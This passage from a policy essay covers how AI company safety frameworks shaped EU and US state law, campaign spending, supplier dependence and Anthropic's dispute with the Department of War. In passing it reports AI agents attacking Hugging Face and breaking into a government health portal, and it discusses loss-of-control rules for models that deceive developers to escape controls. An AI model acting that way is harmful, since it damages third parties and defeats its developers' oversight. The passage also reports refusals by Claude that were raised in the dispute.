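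Rules for frontier AI have moved from company documents into law. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the US government to take certain safety measures. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes the promises as a step towards responsible AI, and mentions an executive order and bipartisan legislation as separate plans of the administration. That September Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for, which results would worry it, and which safeguards it would then apply. The idea was not entirely Anthropic's, since METR, then under an earlier name, was also promoting such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit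 in Seoul to do the same.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it doesn't specify how. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a method. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Developers who sign its safety chapter must write a framework much like those the leading companies already had. They must also send it to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must prove its compliance with the Act another way.

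The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Company frameworks already covered most of these. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but it is not one of the four in the final text. So the companies' choice of which risks to measure may have affected the law as much as their methods did, although officials and academics had also been worrying about the same dangers.

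### California

California's legislators openly built on company practice in SB 53 (2025). They found that major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity, outside assessment, and risks from models used only internally.

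The law sets the topics a developer's framework must cover, but each developer decides what to promise on them. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. It can't be fined for promising little, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This keeps any one company's thresholds from being fixed in law, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less.

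Other parts of the law go beyond what companies had volunteered. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups, not companies: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025). According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener also drew on an expert report that emphasised transparency. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill by Wiener the year before.

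The new bill became weaker on its way to the governor. The bill-tracking service LegiPlex's summary of the August 2025 version includes annual independent audits, which the enacted law lacks. Provisions disappear from bills for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that lobbyists removed the audit provision.

### New York and Illinois

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and two soon used it. New York's legislature had already passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have banned releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text omits the ban and follows California's law much more closely. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*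 (2026) that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers and, like California's, does not require audits.

In Illinois, lawmakers considered nearly four dozen AI bills in two long hearings in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, and *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes private discussions with them and others. The result was SB 315, whose sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said that legislation typically doesn't move so fast but that lawmakers felt they had to hurry. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that lawmakers modelled the bill on the two earlier laws at the urging of industry lobbyists, who wanted a common standard across the states.

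The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten topics almost word for word and adds an annual audit from 2028. The auditor must see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid according to the result. The fine for a repeated violation rises to $3 million.

| Document | Taken over | Added | Dropped or omitted |
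|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Company frameworks with risk thresholds and safeguards | Reports to the AI Office, outside evaluation with exceptions | Compulsory assessment of large-scale discrimination |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Company frameworks, as a legal duty | Fines, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Annual audits |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | California's main duties | Incident reports within 72 hours | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
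| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | California's ten topics and main definitions | Annual audits, higher fines for repeated violations | Child protection plans for chatbots |

The child protection plans come from a stricter bill that Edly-Allen had sponsored in the Senate. She turned to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations, though Moore does not report whose they were. Anthropic supported the stricter bill, so the industry was not united against it.

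The audit requirement is the best candidate for a rule added against industry's wishes, but here too companies disagreed. *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*, a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, while a trade organisation for other AI companies opposed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed even more sharply over another Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to the synopsis of this proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly,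 a developer could also satisfy the bill by agreeing to the safety requirements under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice. OpenAI had proposed a similar way to comply to California Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2025. Company practices that become law can therefore protect developers from liability as well as impose duties on them.

Copying between states saved time but also spread a questionable definition. Under the California law and the Illinois Senate text, the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, within days of the Illinois governor's signature, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The attack might still count under another heading, for models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.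 The definition may therefore exclude many of the incidents that legislators would now most like to hear about. California requires officials to recommend updates every year to its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to its definition of an incident.

The laws now influence company practice in turn. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a new governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The law firm calls the three laws a de facto national framework and advises developers to build one compliance programme for all of them. Once companies have done so, a fourth state that wants different requirements will have to justify them.

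This sequence is good evidence that early company practice can determine the form of later law. It is weaker evidence that the companies got the law they wanted, since advocacy groups sponsored one bill and another bill restored the audits that California had dropped. The sequence also involves only AI developers, which met these problems first because they build the models. Nobody has traced a comparable sequence for a hospital or a bank that uses AI, so the argument that such early adopters can influence rules still depends on analogies like J.P. Morgan's.

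### Who writes Europe's technical standards

Companies have a more formal role in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires these systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, among other things. Engineers need much more detail, such as how to measure accuracy and for which groups of people. The European Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to provide this detail.

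Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, consists mainly of experts sent by national standards bodies. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may use other methods, but they have to prove these are adequate, so most will probably follow the standard.

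The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Members must attend meetings for years, usually without pay from the committee, and a large company can spare an engineer for this more easily than a patients' association can.

The industry's majority of seats doesn't give it a majority of votes, because national bodies vote on the final text. Companies also compete with one another, and the Commission can refuse a standard. The group's count puts a consultant with many kinds of client in the same category as a Microsoft employee. But most of a standard's content takes shape in drafting, long before the vote, and a member who brings a method that already works in a product has an advantage there. Officials who want to overrule the committee need enough expertise to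 see what is wrong with its proposal.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, to detect dangerous abilities and to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways
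- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and has problems corrected

All four had precedents in company practice, and the external audit also had one in Illinois law. But here the government endorsed the practice without making it compulsory. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it has no formal enforcement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the text suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law.

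Each company chooses its own auditor and method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or test, and that the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the digital policy writer James Görgen (2026) objects that no public authority receives the reports. He also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July, which would decide, among other things, how companies report incidents.

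Such a body could have legal effect even though it is private. California and Illinois both require a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading companies agree on a practice and write it into their frameworks, the states can fine them for departing from it, even though no legislature voted on the practice. A smaller developer would also have to explain how it deals with a consensus it had no part in reaching.

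The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the government announced no penalty for breaking them.

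### Raising rivals' costs

A company may support a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). It can pay off immediately, and rivals don't have to leave the market for it to work; they only have to produce less or charge more. Predatory pricing, an older strategy, requires a company to sell at a loss until its rivals give up, and then to recover the money.

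Suppose a rule raises a leader's cost per unit by Δ*c* and the market price by Δ*p*. If the leader still sells *q* units, its profit changes by

(Δ*p* − Δ*c*) × *q*.

If a rule costs the leader $1 per unit and its rivals $4, and the price rises by $2, the leader earns $1 more on every unit. A standard example is American coal mining, where large mechanised mines could accept a high industry-wide wage because they employed fewer miners per tonne than their smaller competitors.

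A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, so it may not raise prices at once. But it takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue and can keep new companies out. If compliance costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size, it takes up 1 per cent of $500 million in revenue but under 0.01 per cent of $65 billion. California and Illinois apply their heaviest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so smaller companies avoid the cost of those duties.

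| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |

The threshold exempts the companies that the cost would hurt most. Among the companies it covers, the burden is heaviest for one that has just crossed it. If that company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $25 million in additional sales to earn back the $5 million cost, so it has some reason to stay just below the threshold. This is a nuisance, but it would hardly protect the largest developers from competitors. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

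Compliance costs are unlikely to be equal in practice. A developer that already has a framework, a testing team and a relationship with an auditor might spend an extra $1 million to comply, while a rival of the same size that starts from nothing might spend $5 million. An early adopter gains this advantage whenever the law follows its practice, and a revenue threshold doesn't remove the advantage over rivals that are also above the threshold.

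Rivals also have higher costs if they can't find out what the rules are. The US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August 2026 to clear up confusion about its voluntary regime for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework remained private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. A company that discussed the requirements with the government can prepare for them months before one that has to guess.

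### The calls for regulation in September 2026

The leading developers repeatedly asked for regulation that September. On the 9th, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI wanted compulsory national rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI also addressed the UN Security Council. According to Görgen, Amodei then took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Republican leader in the US Senate.

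Their stated reasons concern danger and consistency. Amodei argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. OpenAI had told Moore in May that clear rules become more important as systems become more powerful, and that it preferred national standards to separate state laws. It had also published a proposal for a federal framework in June, so its September position was not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal provision by provision. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, so even a sincere company has a reason to want rules for everybody.

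Critics suspect the companies of acting in their own interest. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that form an anti-competitive "moat". Private plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to "pace" development. Görgen objects that companies which failed to contain their own agents are now gaining authority over the rules. He adds that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, but did not tell the government until 10 September.

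Nobody can observe a company's motives, and they are probably mixed. In the same year as Salop and Scheffman's article, the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits didn't show whether the ban was good for anyone else. It makes more sense to ask who a proposed rule would make safer, who would pay for it, and whether its supporters would have to do anything they don't already do.

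The Illinois audit does fairly well by this test. It gives an outsider access to documents that a regulator could not otherwise check, it binds the two companies that supported it, and its threshold exempts small developers. It may still favour companies with mature safety teams, but the public gets something in return. The liability shield in SB 3444 does badly, because developers would gain protection from lawsuits in exchange for publishing documents that the largest of them already publish, and people harmed by a model would bear more of the loss.

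Coordinated pacing is harder to judge because its effect depends on which developers it binds. If a follower is four months behind a leader and the industry's capacity doubles every four months, the leader has twice the follower's capacity. If everyone slows to half speed, that ratio stays the same, but the follower needs eight months instead of four to reach the leader's present position. If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up sooner. An agreement among all developers could therefore reduce the danger and give slow-moving regulators more time, but also protect the leaders' position.

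A national law would have to be judged against the state laws it replaced. Crowell & Moring report that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation. The Illinois Senate text would let developers comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law required audits at least roughly as strict. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring such audits, developers could truthfully say they had asked for regulation, even though the new law would require less of them than Illinois does.

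## Influence through money and dependence

Companies can influence rules in ways that have little to do with expertise. One is political spending, which is deliberate and usually leaves records. Another is structural power, the influence a company has because a government depends on it, even if the company never lobbies.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide where to invest and how many people to employ. Governments can encourage companies to invest and hire but usually can't order them to, and voters punish governments for unemployment. Officials therefore consider what businesses want without being asked.

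Suppose a mayor is considering a new tax that would raise $4 million a year from the data centres in her city. A company is planning another data centre there, which would pay $20 million a year in existing taxes. If she thinks the new tax has a 30 per cent chance of driving that project away, the expected loss is $6 million a year, so she drops the idea. The company hasn't threatened anything and may never learn of the proposal.

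This fear gives a company influence only if the company could plausibly go elsewhere and voters don't care more about something else. Pepper Culpepper examined the second condition in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of political fights over corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public paid little attention, but their influence fell when takeovers became a prominent issue.

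AI may change what officials fear losing. A company that automates most of its work employs fewer people, so a town would lose fewer jobs if the company left. But if a company's AI runs part of a hospital or an army, officials may fear losing the service.

### Campaign money on both sides

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying each quarter, but only as a single total, so the reports don't show how much a company like Google spent on AI policy. Election spending on AI is easier to follow, because two large networks of political groups worked mainly on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Both use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

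Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light national regulation and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) names OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the group's donors. A rival group, Public First, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI.

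| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz | Anthropic (half the money) |
| Funds reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The last two rows come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published soon after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

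People who made money from AI therefore funded both sides of the argument, which is evidence against the idea that the AI industry is united in buying one set of rules. The split isn't simply between OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic gave as a company and Brockman gave as an individual. Both sums are much smaller than the $445 million Elon Musk spent on the elections, but they put the two networks among the largest single-issue groups.

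### New York's 12th district

The most expensive contest between the networks was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, lost the primary in June. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. In a Bloomberg column, Mukunda puts AI billionaires' total spending on the race at more than $29 million.

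The result did little to change how the district's representative might vote on AI, since the winner, according to Mukunda, had co-sponsored the same AI safety bill in the state legislature. Mukunda argues that the spending may have worked anyway, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. This is plausible but hard to test, since a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has no reason to say so.

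The victory also cost the winning side future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, one of the company's leaders, withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million, even though the money was his own. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor whom the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

### What the midterms show about money

Leading the Future won 85 per cent of its races and Public First 59 per cent, but these figures are weak evidence of the effect of their spending, because a group can raise its success rate by supporting people who would have won anyway. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future gave most of its money to likely winners, and that most of its candidates in competitive races lost.

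The most striking loss was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Public First helped Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, win seats in the House.

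Political scientists have long struggled to measure how much campaign money affects votes, because popular candidates attract more of it. Steven Levitt (1994) compared elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal qualities stayed much the same. He found that extra spending had a very small effect on the vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail. Their best estimate of its persuasive effect in general elections was zero, but they found effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels.

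The AI groups' behaviour fits this research. A late-October analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public hostility to AI is another likely reason they held back.

Money may buy access more reliably than it wins elections. Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political organisation request meetings with 191 congressional offices and told only some of them that the visitors were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office had been told. But a politician who accepts help may still disagree with the donor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds in Florida's race for governor, and he then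 endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

Blocking a bill also takes less support than passing one. Most American laws need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a group that opposes new regulation can block it with 41 senators. Leading the Future may therefore get more of what it wants than Public First does for the same money.

None of this spending required an organisation to use AI well. Investors can become rich from AI companies without adopting AI, and a bank that uses AI well may stay out of elections. The midterm spending is therefore evidence about the wealth that AI creates, but only weak evidence that early adopters gain influence.

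### How a customer becomes dependent

Dependence often begins with a pilot. An office tries an AI system with twenty staff, on a contract it could easily cancel. If the pilot goes well, technicians connect the system to the office's records, security officials approve it for confidential work, and managers rewrite procedures around it. Other contractors build products on it, and the staff who remember the old way retire. After three years, the office would have to redo most of this work to change supplier.

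Let *S* be the cost of replacing the system and *d* the amount by which the best alternative would be worse for the customer. The supplier can impose new terms that cost the customer up to

*S* + *d*

before leaving becomes the cheaper choice. During the pilot, *S* might be $50,000. If it has grown to $30 million three years later, the supplier can raise its price considerably, forbid certain uses or refuse to accept liability for mistakes. Many of the steps that raise *S* are the ones an organisation takes to absorb AI, so the customers that benefit most from a system may also find it hardest to leave.

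The supplier may depend on the customer too. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it. A supplier that gets half its revenue from one ministry will be careful not to antagonise it.

Poland is near the start of this process. In November 2026 its defence ministry agreed to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, battlefield analysis software made by the American company Palantir. The defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* objects that this leaves open who updates the software and what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. In response to concerns about Palantir, the minister said that no European company offered the same capabilities. If so, *d* is large even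 before *S* has had time to grow. France, by contrast, said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) is the best-documented test of a supplier's power over a government. Most of the following facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin lists the facts that neither side disputes.

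American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The contract terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce these two limits. The department accepted them at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

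That autumn, while negotiating a wider deployment with Anthropic, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

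Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on production for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

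Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March. Yet the next day one of his under secretaries sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here". By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

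### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had made the designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the first statute, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, did not apply to Anthropic. The department had originally warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but backed away from this claim after Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the department has it.

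The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the government on the second statute on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this statute covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that a supplier's motive doesn't matter. It also concluded that the government had excluded Anthropic because of the contract dispute, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean hostile or deceptive acts here, because otherwise the government could exclude any contractor that openly enforces terms it dislikes.

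The courts also described the limits differently. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, and that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude. *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports that the appeal record described Claude refusing some requests about threat assessments and classified documents. If the national security version also refused such requests, commanders had a practical reason for concern apart from the contract.

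On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed decisions that had favoured the executive.

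Unless the court changes its decision, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling against the wider measures remained in effect after the September decision. Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that even her ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

### Who had power over whom

The government's supporters see a private company trying to limit what an elected government may lawfully do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also the democratic argument that voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

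Anthropic set terms for a military, and the department accepted them for months, but the company had little power to make them last. It could not monitor or stop the department's use of Claude, and it only declined to sell on different terms. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department around the time of the ban. In the formula, *d* may have been small. *S* was larger, since the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and decided that checking each use separately would take too much time and money.

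Anthropic's supporters think the government is coercing a supplier, and the breadth of the measures supports this view. A customer that dislikes a contract can let it end, but Hegseth also tried to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit did not accept that this was retaliation, but its reasoning gives the government a powerful instrument. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could apply to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Contractors who can't tell which of their internal tools fall under the ban may stop using Claude altogether.

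The coercion did not achieve its immediate aim, as Anthropic kept both limits. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that the company's valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and Anthropic evidently did not need a $200 million agreement to survive. A small supplier that sells mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

The dispute is therefore better evidence of a state's power over a supplier than of the reverse. Anthropic did not get its limits into the department's rules, which now call for the opposite. The outcome could still concentrate power. If every supplier accepts "all lawful uses", the executive has one fewer obstacle to using AI to surveil its own citizens, and the remaining limits depend on legislators and courts. A company's terms are a fragile protection for the public anyway, because the company can change them whenever it likes.

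### What governments can do to companies

States have many other means of resisting companies. They can suspend a company's permits, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars in 2023, and sue monopolists. They can also use force, which no AI company can match, although the East India Company once had its own army. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a state can turn another country's dependence on its trade into political power. Akimitsu applies this argument to AI and finds that governments use export controls and industrial policy to contest the most concentrated supplies, such as chips and refined minerals, because competition authorities can't reach suppliers in other countries. The markets for models and cloud computing are less concentrated, so a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can usually find another.

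These powers restrain companies only if officials are willing to use them, and some officials work more closely with suppliers instead. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, an advisory project on future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that in November a judge ordered the project to preserve its records while the main lawsuit continued. The non-profit that runs the project says taking part gives companies no advantage in future contracts. But people who help decide what a military needs can influence what it buys, even if they never discuss a contract.

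### Votes against data centres

Local opposition to data centres is the clearest case of wealthy companies failing to get their way. The projects bring investment and tax revenue, which by Lindblom's account should make officials reluctant to refuse them. Yet 43 American cities had voted to restrict data centres by the November election. HR NEWS attributes the opposition more to electricity bills, which residents can see, than to abstract fears about AI.

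Miller and colleagues report that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio defeated Republican incumbents with campaigns that drew on voters' unease about data centres. Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Democrats did well across the country, so data centres alone can't explain these results. But two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which makes it risky for politicians to side openly with the industry.

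Culpepper's findings help to explain why data centres meet more public resistance than technical standards do. Residents notice a large building and a higher bill, and many will attend a council meeting about them. Few will follow a negotiation over how much computing power makes a model "advanced", so companies' money and officials' dependence meet the least resistance there. A city's refusal also has limited effect, because the company may build in the next county and a local ban on construction does not change the federal rules for AI models.

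## Uneven adoption inside government

A government body already has authority, whereas a company that wants to influence a rule has to inform, persuade or pay somebody, or become so useful that officials are afraid to lose it. If a tax office uses AI to find undeclared income twice as fast, it can send out twice as many demands next month, and the recipients have to pay or appeal. Premise 4, that early adopters can turn capacity into influence over rules, therefore needs little argument when the early adopter is a ministry.

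Which public body adopts AI first matters a great deal, though. Constitutions divide authority so that public bodies can stop one another. A legislature can refuse funding, a court can annul a decision, and a city can sue a national ministry. These bodies can use their powers well only if they understand what they are objecting to. If the executive adopts AI while the legislature and the courts do not, the executive will probably get its way more often, even though nobody's legal powers have changed.

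### The adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies, and that this threatens democratic oversight. Job advertisements from private employers were four times as likely to involve AI as those from public employers. Adoption was also uneven within government, with the Department of Defense accounting for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts.

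Vaintrob expects the gap between government and companies to grow. Agencies have long had too few technical staff, slow purchasing rules and outdated computers. An official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gets little reward if it works. Companies that profit from AI, meanwhile, have more money and experience to help them use the next system.

A government in this position would struggle to supervise AI companies, which might take increasingly consequential actions that regulators neither understand nor monitor. Agencies without their own experts also can't easily compare products or check a supplier's work. Power could shift inside the government too, because an office that uses AI well can handle more work and may gradually take on more responsibility without anyone planning it.

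Vaintrob's essay recommends measures that help agencies adopt AI both quickly and safely, such as hiring technical staff and modernising government data. Gradual adoption gives agencies time to train staff and test systems. If they wait, they may have to adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, such as a foreign attack on government computers. By then the systems may be more dangerous when they fail, and there may be fewer suppliers to choose from. The essay also suggests preparing teams of outside experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency.

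A government needs both competence and the will to act. Some readers of the essay doubted that competence is what AI regulation lacks, since the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 was competently written. But an audit law achieves little if no official can understand the audits.

Readers also worried that officials who rely on AI every day would become reluctant to restrict it. The Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic is only a partial counterexample, because the department wanted fewer limits on its use of AI. Another worry was that a more capable government might use its capacity against the public. Vaintrob acknowledges that people who control government AI could misuse it, but the claim that gradual adoption is much safer is based on reasoning rather than a comparison of agencies that adopted AI at different speeds.

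### Public employees and private employees

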